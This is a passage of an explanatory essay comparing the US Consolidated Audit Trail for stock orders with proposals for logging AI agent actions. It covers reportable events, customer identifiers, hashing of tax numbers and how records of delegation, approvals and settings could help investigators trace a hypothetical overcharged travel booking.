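# Lessons for logging AI agent actions from the building of financial market audit trails

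## Why markets built order-level audit trails, and why AI agents raise the same problem

An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets someone else work out later who did what. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) database links order events across all stock and options markets. Regulators and exchanges took fourteen years to get from the first proposal to a finished system, and they still disagree about what it should cost, what personal data it should hold and who should run it.

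Companies that run AI agents now face a related problem. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task with limited supervision. One task can pass through several organisations within seconds, and each records only its own part. Stock markets faced this problem decades earlier, with data far more regular than what AI agents produce.

### Orders, trades and the firms in between

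An order is an instruction to buy or sell a security, such as a share of stock. A trade happens if somebody takes the other side. According to FINRA's *How Online Stock Trading Works* (2024), an online order goes first to the customer's broker, which checks it against the law and the firm's own policies and then decides where to send it. The broker may choose an exchange, which is a marketplace that quotes the prices buyers and sellers are looking for, a trading venue that is not an exchange, or a wholesale broker, which can fill the order from its own inventory or send it on again. The order may fill completely, partly or not at all.

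The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates brokers but is not a government agency. US law leaves much of the daily policing of markets to self-regulatory organisations (SROs). FINRA and every exchange are SROs, and each must make its members obey securities law and its own rules. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) puts the number of SROs at 29. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for securities markets, oversees them.

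Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker passes the order to a second broker, which sends an order for 600 to one exchange and an order for 400 to another. The first exchange fills all 600, but the second fills only 100, and the customer cancels the other 300. A list of completed trades will include the 700 shares bought on the two exchanges, but not the original order for 1,000, the handover between the brokers, or the cancelled order for 300.

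### What completed trades leave out

The missing 300 shares would hardly matter if every customer were honest, but some traders make money from orders they never mean to complete. In "layering" or "spoofing", a trader places orders to trick others into trading at an artificial price and then cancels them, as the SEC (2014) described when it charged the owner of a New Jersey brokerage firm.

Suppose a stock trades at about $10.00 and a trader wants to sell 500 shares for more. The trader offers them at $10.05, then enters a string of large buy orders just below the market price. Other people see what looks like strong demand, raise their bids and buy the 500 shares at $10.05. The trader immediately cancels the buy orders. The trade record shows one ordinary-looking sale, and all the evidence of the trick is in orders that never became trades. The SEC (2017) accused Avalon FA, a Ukraine-based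 trading firm, of manipulating US markets hundreds of thousands of times, and alleged that this tactic, known as layering, had brought it more than $21 million in five years.

Order-level data, meaning records of every order including those changed or cancelled, make it possible to detect such schemes. They are not enough by themselves, because a trader can enter the false orders through one broker and the real one through another. In *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the release adopting the rule behind the CAT, the SEC argued that no amount of technical skill could detect schemes spread over many brokers unless the data also identified the customer consistently across all of them. The lack of customer data also led to false alarms, because when surveillance staff could see only a broker's total activity, the combined orders of many innocent customers sometimes looked like manipulation.

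### From blue paper to a single database

For several decades, regulators investigated trading by having brokers fill in forms with details of their customers' trades. The forms were known as blue sheets, after the colour of the paper. In the late 1980s, as trading volumes rose, the SEC and the SROs replaced them with a common electronic format (SEC, *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails*, 2026). Regulators still use these electronic blue sheets.

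They suit a narrow inquiry, such as which customers bought one company's shares just before a takeover. For anything wider they worked badly, and the SEC listed the reasons in 2012:

- Blue sheets covered completed trades only, and in general gave the date of each trade without the time.
- When a broker filled an order through many small trades and booked them at an average price, the details of the individual trades usually disappeared.
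- The same customer could appear under different names at different brokers.
- Regulators had to ask each broker separately, so that rebuilding one day's trading in one security could take hundreds of requests, and complete answers could take days or weeks.

The first large order-level trails came out of enforcement cases. In 1996, a settled SEC order required the National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became FINRA, to build the Order Audit Trail System (OATS), a time-sequenced record of orders and trades in Nasdaq-listed stocks. Another settled order, in 2000, required a group of options exchanges to build what became the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System. The New York Stock Exchange had started its own order tracking system in 1999. Each trail covered its builder's market, which probably explains much of the patchwork that followed.

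OATS later grew to cover all exchange-listed stocks, but it still left out activity on the exchanges, market makers' own orders, and all options activity. Although the options trail was called "consolidated," each exchange kept its own version, in its own format and with its own extra items.

For the 1,000-share order, both brokers report to OATS. The two exchanges keep separate records, which an SEC investigator has to request and convert into a common format. None of these records identifies the customer, so the investigator also has to request blue sheets and join them to the other records without an automated process. The blue sheets lack times, so to establish exactly when the customer traded, the investigator needs a third set of data from the broker's order-handling system. The SEC wrote that such work could take many months and that investigators sometimes gave up on establishing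 the times.

FINRA tried to join the pieces in advance. It ran more than 150 checks on every order event, over 40 billion checks a day, and rejected almost 425,000 reports daily for correction. FINRA estimated that it rejected only about 0.1% of the data that brokers reported in the winter of 2011–12. But finding and fixing the errors took time, and surveillance across firms typically began only five business days after the data arrived. If one broker reported sending an order to another and the second never reported receiving it, FINRA marked the record as unmatched and neither firm ever corrected it.

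FINRA also could not match about 2% of the OATS data on exchange orders with the exchanges' own records. That gap may be tolerable in a study of average behaviour, but it is a bigger problem for an investigator following one order, because a single missing link can disconnect part of the order's history from the rest.

The SEC judged market data by its accuracy, completeness, accessibility and timeliness, and the existing audit trails fell short on all four. On 26 May 2010 it proposed Rule 613, which would require the exchanges and FINRA to build a single trail for every market. This was twenty days after the Flash Crash, when broad share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and soon rebounded. The SEC adopted the rule on 18 July 2012 and approved the plan from the exchanges and FINRA on 15 November 2016, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017). FINRA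 retired its older trail, OATS, in September 2021, and on 15 July 2024 the exchanges and FINRA declared the Consolidated Audit Trail fully implemented. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and take direct control of the system.

### AI agents and the companies around them

The basic terms for AI agents are newer than those for markets. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "agent" for systems that act directly in the world towards long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction about how to proceed. This definition excludes an image classifier but includes a language model that can plan and book a holiday, provided that it has access to outside software. The model uses that software through tool calls, which are requests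 to do things such as run a search, make a payment or change a file.

Several parties are involved with an AI agent. The developer builds the system or a component of it. The deployer operates it and offers it to users, who give it instructions. A tool provider maintains an outside service that the agent calls, such as a flight-booking site. One company may fill several of these roles, or different companies may fill them. For example, Microsoft has put OpenAI's models into its own products, so Microsoft is the deployer and OpenAI is the developer.

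Agents can also start sub-agents, which may be copies of the first agent handling part of the task or more specialised systems. Chan and colleagues note that each sub-agent is another thing that can malfunction or be attacked, and that stopping an agent may mean stopping its sub-agents too. They add that there was no established way to tell when an agent had created one.

Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's agent for a return flight costing no more than $600. The agent hands the booking to a second agent run by another company, which calls an airline's reservation system and then a payment firm's system. The traveller's card shows a $900 charge. Somebody has to find out whether the traveller's limit got lost between the two agents, whether the second agent ignored it, or whether the fare changed between the search and the payment. The table pairs the records available in this case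 with those for the share order. The pairing is inferred from the definitions above and how brokers handle orders.

| Share order | What its own records hold | Travel booking | What its own records hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First broker | The customer's identity and instruction; the handover to the second broker | Travel company | The traveller's request; the message to the second agent and the reply |
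| Second broker | The order as received; the split into 600 and 400 shares | Company running the second agent | The task as received; the calls to the airline and the payment firm |
| First exchange | An order for 600 shares and the resulting trades | Airline | A reservation request, a fare and a ticket |
| Second exchange | An order for 400 shares, trades for 100 and a cancellation of 300 | Payment firm | A request to charge $900 and its approval |

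A deployer generally has access to all of its agent's outputs, as Chan and colleagues note, while a tool provider knows only about the requests that concern its own service. The deployer is therefore the natural record keeper when only one deployer is involved. Here there are two, and the travel company can't see what happens after the other company's agent takes over. Parts of the record may also never have existed, because a deployer can choose not to store what users type, and some promise business customers that they will log neither inputs nor outputs.

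### Who has drawn the comparison, and where it strains

Few authors have compared agent logs with market audit trails. Chan and colleagues come close in their case for "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They argue that an agent working without a human in the loop can take several consequential actions before anyone notices. They also point out that people already check work they delegate, as employers do through performance reviews and shareholders through financial audits, and that regulators already monitor some automated programs, including trading algorithms. For agents, they assess identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs, including its tool calls, so that investigators can later trace the source of a harm.

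Several of the paper's examples come from finance. The authors use the Flash Crash to illustrate how automated systems can enter destabilising feedback loops. They suggest that agents which trade might deserve monitoring at least as strict as human traders receive, and mention that the US futures regulator collects identifiable data on large traders to add up their activity across accounts and brokers. The CAT's designers wanted something similar. The regulators' trouble in following orders from one firm's records to another's is a separate lesson from the paper's warning about how algorithms interact, and applying it to agents is largely inference.

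Chan and colleagues do not call for immediate adoption of any of these measures either. They warn that if agents take over much of what people do, information about agents becomes information about their users, and deployers would be a convenient point from which to watch those users.

Agent actions are also more varied than order events. Rule 613 names a small, fixed set of order events (origination, routing, modification, cancellation and execution), and the terms of an order, such as its price and size, fit into standard fields. An agent with a web browser and permission to run code can do many things that nobody listed in advance, and each tool provider describes them in its own way.

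Regulators also know who the market participants are, because brokers and exchanges have to register. They can give each one a code and pursue any that fails to report. But a user can download an AI agent and run it on private hardware, leaving no deployer to keep a log or respond to a regulator.

The last difference is that an action log may contain free text, including the traveller's message, the agent's written reasoning and the contents of a web page it read. OATS could automatically reject a report that gave a limit price but no code for how long the order should stand. With free text, a format check can confirm that the text is there, but not whether the reasoning accurately explains why the agent paid $900. The traveller's message may also include a passport number or a medical reason for the trip.

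## Deciding which events to record

Brokers and exchanges do not tell the CAT everything that happens to an order. They report a fixed list of steps, called reportable events, with set details for each. According to the SEC's April 2026 concept release, the CAT collects reports when:

- a broker receives an order from a customer or originates one itself
- a firm routes an order to another broker or to an exchange
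- a broker or exchange receives an order that another firm has routed to it
- someone modifies an order
- someone cancels an order
- an order executes, which means that it results in a trade

When the SEC adopted Rule 613 in 2012, it named eleven data items for these events. Three are codes for the customer, the order and the reporting firm. Others give the date and time, the desk that handled the order inside a firm, and the price and remaining size after a change. For a trade, the items also include its price and size, whether the broker was acting for itself or for a customer, and whether the trade also went into the public trade reports.

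The order's "material terms" have caused more argument than any other item. They include the security, the price, the size, whether the order is to buy or sell, how long it stays in effect, and any special handling instructions.

### The 1,000-share order as a set of reports

The exchanges and FINRA run the CAT under a joint agreement, the CAT NMS Plan, and publish worked examples showing brokers how to report. *Industry Member Tech Specs Reporting Scenarios v4.13* (CAT NMS Plan, 2025) includes one example in which an order for 1,000 shares at $10.00 passes through two brokers to an exchange, and another in which a broker splits an order between destinations. Combined, these examples give most of the reports for the order followed here. The cancellation rows are inferred from the list of events.

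| | Who files it | Report | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First broker | New order | Buy 1,000 shares at $10.00; a code for the customer's account |
| 2 | First broker | Order route | 1,000 shares sent to the second broker |
| 3 | Second broker | Order accepted | 1,000 shares received from the first broker |
| 4 | Second broker | Order route | 600 shares sent to the first exchange |
| 5 | Second broker | Order route | 400 shares sent to the second exchange |
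| 6 | First exchange | Order accepted | 600 shares received |
| 7 | First exchange | Trade | 600 shares bought, with the price |
| 8 | Second exchange | Order accepted | 400 shares received |
| 9 | Second exchange | Trade | 100 shares bought, with the price |
| 10 | First broker | Cancellation | The customer's instruction to cancel 300 shares |
| 11 | Second broker | Cancellation | The instruction as passed on by the first broker |
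| 12 | Second exchange | Cancellation | 300 shares withdrawn |

Twelve reports is close to the minimum. An exchange that fills 600 shares in several pieces files a trade report for each piece, and the specifications have separate events for cancelling an order and cancelling a route. The published example of a new-order report has 19 fields and omits others. Besides the terms of the order, the fields show details such as whether a person handled the event manually and what type of account the order came from.

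Rows 2 and 3 describe the same handover. The first broker reports sending the order, the second reports receiving it, and both reports include the price and size. The SEC asked in April 2026 whether to keep this "two-sided" reporting. The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade with their own money, had urged the SEC to drop duplicate reports of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges. If only recipients had to report, rows 2, 4 and 5 would be dropped. But if the second broker then failed to report the order, there would be no record of the handover. With two-sided reporting, the first broker's unmatched report would show that something was missing.

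Even a list of six kinds of event can be hard to apply. The January 2025 edition of the worked examples runs to more than 820 pages and covers fractional shares, reinvested dividends, orders entered in the wrong account, and trades that a broker makes by shouting across an exchange floor. The operators keep the examples separate from the technical specifications because they expected to change the examples more often, and they have. CAT NMS Plan's *Phase 2d Industry Member Reporting Scenarios* lists more than 40 versions between October 2018 and July 2026.

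### Arguments at the edge of the list

Most of the long disputes have been about what counts as an order or as one of its terms. Rule 613 treats any bid or offer as an order, but people in markets make some bids and offers in ways that leave no clear record.

On the exchanges that still have trading floors, brokers announce orders aloud and market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, call out prices. The company that runs the CAT disputes that the system's plan requires this speech to be reported. The exchanges and FINRA asked the SEC to exclude it permanently, but they had not shown that a permanent exception was necessary or appropriate, so in June 2025 the SEC excluded it only until 31 July 2030.

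The argument was largely about cost. One proposal would have had each floor participant hire a full-time employee just to report to the CAT. The SEC thought there must be cheaper ways, since floor traders already carry handheld devices and much of the information is in electronic systems. It also pointed out that the industry's cost estimates included spoken and manual dealing away from the floor, which is harder to capture. In the concept release, the SEC asks whether AI could monitor floor speech and how to stop such a system from storing conversations unrelated to reportable orders.

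Requests for quotes raise a different problem, because the data are already electronic. A trader who wants to buy a large block of shares may first ask several dealers for a price. Some replies are "immediately actionable", meaning the trader can accept one and complete the trade. Others require further action from the dealer before a trade can happen. The SEC postponed the reporting requirement for these not-yet-actionable replies from August 2024 to August 2026. Then, on 23 January 2026, it lifted the requirement indefinitely because it had decided that the reports' value to regulators did not justify the difficulty and cost. The CAT's operators removed the requirement from the technical specifications on 30 April, according to CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026).

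The SEC justified the exemption by noting that if a quote leads to a trade, the CAT will still receive the order activity that follows. But the CAT won't receive exempt quotes that don't lead to a trade, so the exemption leaves a small version of the blind spot that order-level data were meant to remove.

"Port-level settings" are terms of an order that don't appear in the order message. A port is a connection through which a broker sends orders to an exchange or another trading venue, and the broker can have one instruction applied to every order that arrives through it. Suppose the second broker's port at the second exchange is set to "do not route". That setting could explain why the exchange left 300 shares unfilled when it might have sent them to another market, but an investigator would find no sign of it in the broker's message.

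The SEC holds that when a port setting communicates a material term, both the sender and the receiver have to report it. Parts of the industry have never accepted this. Senders objected that the settings aren't in their standard messages or their books. In response, the SEC excused them in November 2023 from reporting six settings on exchange ports, and in January 2026 from reporting any port settings, including those at brokers and off-exchange venues. The receiver still has to report them. In the concept release, the SEC asks whether it should drop the requirement altogether, and whether regulators could still understand trading if "potentially unknown" terms were missing from the data.

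The last dispute concerns "representative orders". A broker may combine several customers' orders into one of these larger orders and send it to the market. The CAT is supposed to link the representative order to each customer order inside it. Some brokers receive customer orders on one system and trade on another, with no direct link between the two, so they can't readily report the connection. Successive editions of the worked examples gave the deadline as July 2023, July 2024, January 2025 and July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC granted relief until January 2028, and it is now asking whether to extend the relief again or make it permanent.

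An end date on an exemption forces regulators to review it, but the history of combined orders suggests that a date alone doesn't produce a solution. The SEC's decisions on quotes and port settings are a more useful model. In both, the SEC allowed one record to be left out because another record, which somebody still had to file, would contain much of the same information. Anyone shortening a list of events to log for AI agents could apply the same test.

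The list of events is not settled either. The questions in the concept release include which quotes, orders, requests, rejections and trades the CAT should capture, and in how much detail. SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, has called the specifications and the resulting database "unnecessarily large and complex". For now, though, exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same information under the November 2026 proposal to put the SEC in charge, according to Legis1.

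### What an agent's log could contain

No regulator has drawn up a comparable list for AI agents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from what an investigator would need after something had gone wrong. They propose that developers and deployers keep three kinds of information:

- activity logs, with the inputs and outputs of each component of the system
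- documentation of the system itself
- information about the tools that the agent used

They chose these to help investigators decide between possible causes, including flaws in the system, something in its surroundings, and a misunderstanding of the user's request. They worry that public incident reports leave out useful but sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning or browser history.

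For the traveller who asked for a flight under $600 and paid $900, the activity logs would show what each agent received and passed on. The documentation would show which model each company was running and the model's standing instructions. Information about the tools might show that the airline's search quoted fares without taxes. But these categories of evidence don't specify a format, so two companies could keep all of it in formats that no program could compare.

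*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for recording agent actions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is one person's proposal, not a standard, and expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

Every record in Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields. Some identify the record, the record before it, the session, the agent and the version of the agent's software. Others give the time, the type of action, its details and its outcome. One is a grade for how well the agent's identity has been verified. Another shows whether the component wrote the record before, during or after the action. The last is a hash of the previous record, which is a short code computed from the record's data. The same data always give the same code,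 but nobody can turn the code back into the data. Including the hash makes later tampering detectable.

There are only seven types of action: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error and "lifecycle", which covers starts, stops and configuration changes. Another 15 fields are optional, including the name of the language model, the estimated cost of an action and a note of any human intervention.

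The OpenTelemetry project, by contrast, publishes shared names for the data that software emits while running, so that monitoring tools from different suppliers can read it. The 2025 version of its conventions for generative AI, which was still in development, was designed mainly for engineers who want to know why a system is slow, expensive or broken. It includes names for operations such as calling a model, invoking an agent and executing a tool. It has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered, and for the number of tokens, or pieces of text, going in and out. Recording the messages themselves is optional.

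The table gives a minimal list of seven events and shows where each would fit in the travel booking. Both the list and the matching are inferred.

| Event | In the travel booking | Sharif's draft | OpenTelemetry, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The traveller asks for a return flight for at most $600 | No type of its own; optional hash of the input | Optional text of the message |
| Model call | The travel company's model decides to hand over the booking | Decision; model name optional | Model operation, with both model names |
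| Delegation | The travel company's agent sends the task to the second company's agent | Delegation, with a hash of the task; constraints optional | Agent invocation |
| Tool call | The second agent asks the airline for a seat, and later asks the payment firm for $900 | Tool call, with a hash of the request | Tool execution; content of the request optional |
| Result | The airline returns a fare; the payment firm approves the charge | Tool response, with a hash of the reply | Optional result of the tool execution |
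| Approval | A person or an automatic check allows the payment | Decision, or escalation if the agent refers the matter to a person | No operation of its own |
| Change of model or settings | The second company moves to a new model version | Lifecycle | A different model name in later records |

To protect personal data, Sharif's draft forbids recording raw inputs and outputs in the audit log. In this investigation, the mandatory fields would show that the first agent delegated a task and the second called the airline and the payment firm, and in what order. But they would omit the $600 limit and the $900 charge, much as if a market order report left out the price.

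Hashes can still show that a message arrived intact, if the hash of the task that the travel company sent matches the hash of the input that the second company received. For this to work, both companies have to prepare the text in exactly the same way before hashing it. Even if the hashes match, the travel company's agent could still have left the limit out before sending the message.

The draft offers two optional ways around the problem. A deployer may keep the raw data in a separate system with restricted access and link it to the audit log by record number. The delegation record can also list constraints, which could include "maximum $600" in plain words. The CAT requires price and size because an order makes little sense without them. For the same reason, a spending limit and the amount charged should be mandatory in the record of any agent that can spend money.

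### Recording approvals and standing settings

Approval deserves its own place in the list because an investigator of the travel booking will want to know whether anything checked the $900 payment before it went through. The CAT's events don't raise that question. Sharif argues that a record written afterwards can't prove that a check took place beforehand. The draft therefore requires any refusal by a policy check, and any referral to a person, to be logged before the action would take place. For high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act, every payment, delegation and change to outside data needs a record beforehand, and normally a second one afterwards with the result.

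A flight-booking agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, so under the draft its deployer could wait until after making an approved payment to record it. An amendment postponed the Act's high-risk logging duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), but the draft treats them as having taken effect in August 2026.

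The draft records the outcome "success" both before an action, to mean that the agent had permission to proceed, and afterwards, to mean that the action worked. A program that counted successes would therefore count some payments twice and include others that were authorised but never completed. The CAT avoids this kind of confusion by giving an accepted order and a trade different event types.

Settings changes are the closest match to the port problem. A company can give its agent standing instructions, a spending limit and permission to use certain tools. These affect every booking but don't appear in any traveller's messages. If the second company's agent has a standing instruction to prefer flexible tickets, that might explain the $900 fare better than anything in the conversation.

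Sharif recommends, but does not require, that the first record of each session include the list of available tools and a hash of the configuration. Sharif requires the version of the agent's software but makes the name of the model optional. That seems the wrong way round for a company that rents its model from another company, since the model can change while the company's own software stays the same. Recording the model and the main settings at the start of each task, and again whenever they change, would avoid repeating them in every record. The SEC's compromise on ports also suggests that whoever holds a setting should record it.

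### A small core or a complete recording

The CAT's fixed list of event types lets a regulator run the same query on every broker's data. The regulator can find all cancelled buy orders in one stock within a given minute, for example, because every firm reports a cancellation as the same type of event. A log of agent actions can have a fixed list of the forms those actions take, even though no one can list everything an agent might do. The type "tool call" covers a fare search, a deleted file and a payment, so a new tool doesn't need a new type.

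This flexibility hides the differences an investigator cares about most. Someone looking for every payment made by agents in one afternoon would find millions of tool calls, with no common name for a payment. One remedy is a mandatory field for the effect of an action, with a few values such as "reads information", "changes outside data", "sends a message" and "moves money". Sharif's rules for high-risk systems already depend on distinctions of this kind, so deployers would have to draw them anyway. Some actions would be hard to classify, such as holding an airline seat for 24 hours, which costs nothing but changes the airline's inventory.

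The 820 pages of CAT examples suggest how much work deciding that could take, even for a market with standard products and registered firms. They also depend on a body with the authority to issue them, and no such body exists for agents. Sharif proposes public registries for action types and outcomes, which could keep the names consistent, but a registry wouldn't settle whether a particular seat hold counts as a change to outside data.

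The opposite approach is to record everything, so that nobody has to guess in advance which details will matter. Before the booking went wrong, few people designing a log would have added a field for whether a fare included tax. If the company had kept the airline's full reply, an investigator could check it. Ezell and colleagues lean toward this approach when they ask for the inputs and outputs of every component.

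Recording everything incurs storage costs and puts users' privacy at risk, and the port dispute exposed another weakness. A broker could save every order message it sent and still have no record of a term that applied to all of them. The record usually covers only what passes through the point where someone placed the recorder. For an agent, that point might be the connection to the model, and the record would then miss a spending limit enforced by the payment software. A company that wants a complete record still has to list the places where instructions and settings can enter.

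A small mandatory core of records is probably the better design, with the fuller material kept for as long as investigators are likely to need it. The core would consist of the seven events in the table, with the effect of each action, any limits on the task, the amounts of money involved and the model in use. Companies could add other details. Sharif's format allows this, and programs that process the records are meant to preserve details they do not recognise.

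Extensions can lead to mismatched records, as the options exchanges' audit trails showed. For the CAT, the SEC proposed in 2010 that every firm report in one uniform format. The rule adopted in 2012 instead let the exchanges and FINRA accept several formats, provided that regulators received uniform data. By April 2026 the SEC was reporting that converting between formats used up computing power and caused problems for staff interpreting the results. It now asks whether all firms should report in a common standard, such as the FIX protocol, which many already use to send orders.

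This suggests that companies logging agent actions should be free to add fields but not to rename or reformat the core ones. If the travel company writes the limit as "600 USD" and the second company writes "budget: medium", both have filled in the field, but an investigator can't tell whether the second agent broke the traveller's instruction.

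## Identifying who acted and on whose behalf

The CAT uses four main codes to show who was behind an order:

- a firm code, for the broker or exchange that handled the order
- the Firm Designated ID (FDID), for the account the order came from
- the CAT Customer ID (CCID), for the customer behind the account, whichever broker holds it
- the Large Trader ID (LTID), for customers who trade in very large amounts

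A single code would be simpler, but a customer can have accounts at several brokers, and an order can pass through firms that know nothing about the customer. In the example, the second broker knows only that the first broker sent it an order for 1,000 shares.

### Firms, accounts and large traders

Long before the CAT, brokers had codes called market participant identifiers, which FINRA and each exchange assign to their members. A large broker may have several for its different trading desks. Rule 613 called for one new code per broker, to be used everywhere. The SEC's *Order Granting Exemptions from Certain Provisions of Rule 613* (2016) let brokers keep their existing codes, provided that the CAT's central system matched each one to its broker. The exchanges and FINRA had argued that regulators could learn more from the existing codes, because these could identify a single desk, and that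 much of their surveillance already used them.

A broker may also hire another company to file its reports. The CAT NMS Plan's *Reference Database Technical Specifications* (2026) requires each file of customer and account data to include one number for the broker and another for the company that submitted it. The system checks that the broker has authorised that company to report on its behalf.

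The FDID is a code that the broker creates for each trading account. Under the 2016 proposal, it could be the account number, and it had to be unique only on a given day. Brokers now may not use a customer's real account number, and the code must stay the same over time and across every system and outside vendor the broker uses. A broker can replace an FDID only in a few situations, such as when it moves to a new computer system.

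The first broker puts the customer's FDID on its report of the new 1,000-share order. The second broker and the exchanges don't report the FDID, so their records can be traced to the customer only through the links between reports.

Large traders do have an ID number that all their brokers share. A separate SEC rule, adopted in 2011, required anyone who traded at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times as much in a month, to register with the SEC. The SEC gave each of these traders a large trader identification number (LTID) to pass on to its brokers. Brokers must still report LTIDs to the CAT where they apply, according to Mondaq's *SEC Grants Further Relief from Including Personally Identifiable Information in CAT Reporting*.

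### Why ordinary customers have no shared number

Rule 613 originally required something similar for everyone. Each customer would have had one number, which every broker would have put on that customer's new orders. In January 2015 the exchanges and FINRA asked the SEC to let brokers report their own account codes instead. The central system would still assign each customer a single number, but only regulators would have access to it.

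Their best argument was about security. Brokers vary in how well they protect data, and a thief who stole a customer's universal number from one broker would have it for all of them. The number would have had much the same weakness as a Social Security number, because thousands of firms would have held it and it would have identified the same person everywhere.

The other arguments were practical. A new customer would have had to wait while the broker obtained a number from the central system, and many customers want to trade immediately. Each order from an investment club with twenty members would have needed twenty customer numbers instead of one account code.

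The industry also put the cost of using universal numbers at $195 million or more for the 250 largest reporting brokers. It assumed each firm would need 30 months of one person's work at $1,200 a day, or about $780,000. Those 250 firms were 11% of the brokers expected to report, so the total would have been higher. But the exchanges and FINRA gave no estimate for their own method, so the figure doesn't show how much that method would save. The SEC granted the exemption on 1 March 2016 without deciding which method was better. It wanted the plan to include the alternative when the public commented.

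The same order also reduced what brokers must report about cancellations and changes. Rule 613 would have identified the person who cancelled or changed an order, but brokers now report only whether the instruction came from the customer or whether the broker or exchange acted on its own. If a married couple own the account behind the 1,000-share order, the CAT shows that the customer cancelled the last 300 shares but not which spouse did, so a regulator who needs to know has to ask the broker.

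This distinction between the customer and the broker matters more for an AI agent than it does in the market. If the travel agent changes a flight, the log should show whether the traveller asked for the change or the agent decided on it. Sharif's proposed log format has an optional note for human intervention, but a missing note would not prove that the agent acted alone.

### How a tax number becomes a customer code

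The original plan for the CAT was to collect customers' Social Security numbers. The SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Exemptive Relief* (2020) replaced it with a method that security officers from the CAT and the exchanges had developed with experts from brokers. For a customer with a US tax number, it works like this:

1. The broker writes the number in a fixed format, such as 999-99-9999, including the hyphens. If one broker left them out, the same customer would end up with two codes.
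2. The broker runs the number through SHA-256, a standard hash function. The result is a string of 64 characters, the Transformed Identifier (TID).
3. The broker sends the CAT two files, one with FDIDs and account details and the other with TIDs. A record number in both files shows which TID belongs to which customer.
4. The TIDs go to an isolated part of the central system, the CCID Subsystem, which turns each TID into a CCID. The same TID always produces the same CCID, so the customer has one CCID across all brokers.
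5. The subsystem passes the CCID and the record number to the part that holds the account details. That part never receives the TID, and the broker never receives the CCID.

An investigator looking at the 1,000-share order can use the FDID to find the customer's CCID, and the CCID to find the customer's accounts at other brokers, without seeing a tax number. In February 2025 the SEC decided that the CAT did not need these customers' names, addresses and birth years, but it still required brokers to report the FDID and the transformed tax number.

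### What the method protects

The CAT no longer needs a central list of investors' tax numbers, which would have been an obvious target for identity thieves. The order data contains FDIDs and the account data contains CCIDs, and neither would be much use to someone trying to open a credit card in a customer's name.

The first hash gives much less protection than it seems to. Although nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, anyone who obtained a TID could hash every possible Social Security number and look for the match. The numbers have nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them, and a good graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second. The published method uses no secret key at this step, and a key that every broker had to share would be hard to keep secret.

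The CAT's error checks seem to depend on this weakness. The central system rejects TIDs made from impossible numbers, such as those beginning with 000 or 666. Since it receives only the hash, the obvious way to detect these TIDs is to hash the impossible numbers in advance and look for matches.

Protection therefore has to come from the second step and from keeping the systems apart. The operators describe the CCID as "cryptographically randomized" and impossible to turn back into a TID. Such a code requires either a secret key or a protected table that pairs TIDs with CCIDs. The CCID Subsystem also keeps the TIDs to match them consistently, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy*, a summary of a January 2026 SEC order. The CAT doesn't store tax numbers, but a thief who got into that subsystem could probably work them out.

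Regulators can still identify customers under this method. Brokers still have the tax numbers, and regulators can ask for them directly or through electronic blue sheets. A regulator who already has a person's number can have it converted into a CCID and search for that person's trades. As a condition of its 2020 order, the SEC required that the system be able to convert many numbers at once.

The central system can reject an impossible tax number but can't check whether a valid one belongs to the right customer. If a clerk at the first broker mistypes a digit, the 1,000-share order may appear in a stranger's trading history. So when a broker changes a customer's tax number, it has to give a reason. The CAT links the old and new codes if the customer's number really changed, but not if the old number was a mistake. In that case, the broker reports that the old code should never have been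 on the account. A broker that can't find out what happened may report "other".

Foreign customers with no US tax number are harder to follow. Brokers hash another identifier, such as a national tax, passport or driving licence number. The operators set an order of preference, but a broker can only use the identifiers it has. A customer who gave one broker a passport number and another a national tax number would probably have two CCIDs, and the codes would not show that both belong to the same customer.

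### Europe's codes for trading algorithms

None of the CAT's four codes shows whether a person or a computer program decided to trade. European rules require this information, and they are the closest precedent in financial markets for identifying an AI agent.

Under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities markets, which took effect in January 2018, investment firms report their transactions to national regulators. Each report has separate fields for the person or algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision and the one responsible for carrying it out. Exchanges and other trading venues must keep the same two items in their order records.

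If the 1,000-share order were placed in Europe, neither broker would name an algorithm for the investment decision, because the customer made it. But if the second broker used a program to decide to send 600 shares to one exchange and 400 to the other, it would put that program's code in the execution field.

Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/590, each firm creates identifiers for its own algorithms. Each identifier must be unique to one set of computer code or one trading strategy, regardless of which markets the algorithm trades in. The firm must use it consistently and can never give it to another algorithm. If several people or algorithms took part in the execution, the firm must decide which was mainly responsible, using criteria it set beforehand.

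This last requirement would be useful for agents. The travel company and the second company could agree in advance that whichever agent calls the payment system is responsible for checking the price. Otherwise they would have to argue about it after the traveller complained.

The European codes also have limits as a model. A regulator can't interpret a code until the firm explains what the algorithm does. The code also identifies the program rather than each running copy, so if the second broker ran the same program on ten computers, all ten would have the same code. That may be enough for a trading algorithm, which follows the same instructions every time, but two initially identical copies of an AI agent can behave differently because they have read different things.

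### Five identities in one travel booking

An investigator who asks which agent paid $900 for the traveller's flight could be asking any of several questions. The table lists these questions, which are inferred from the example.

| Identity | In the travel booking | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
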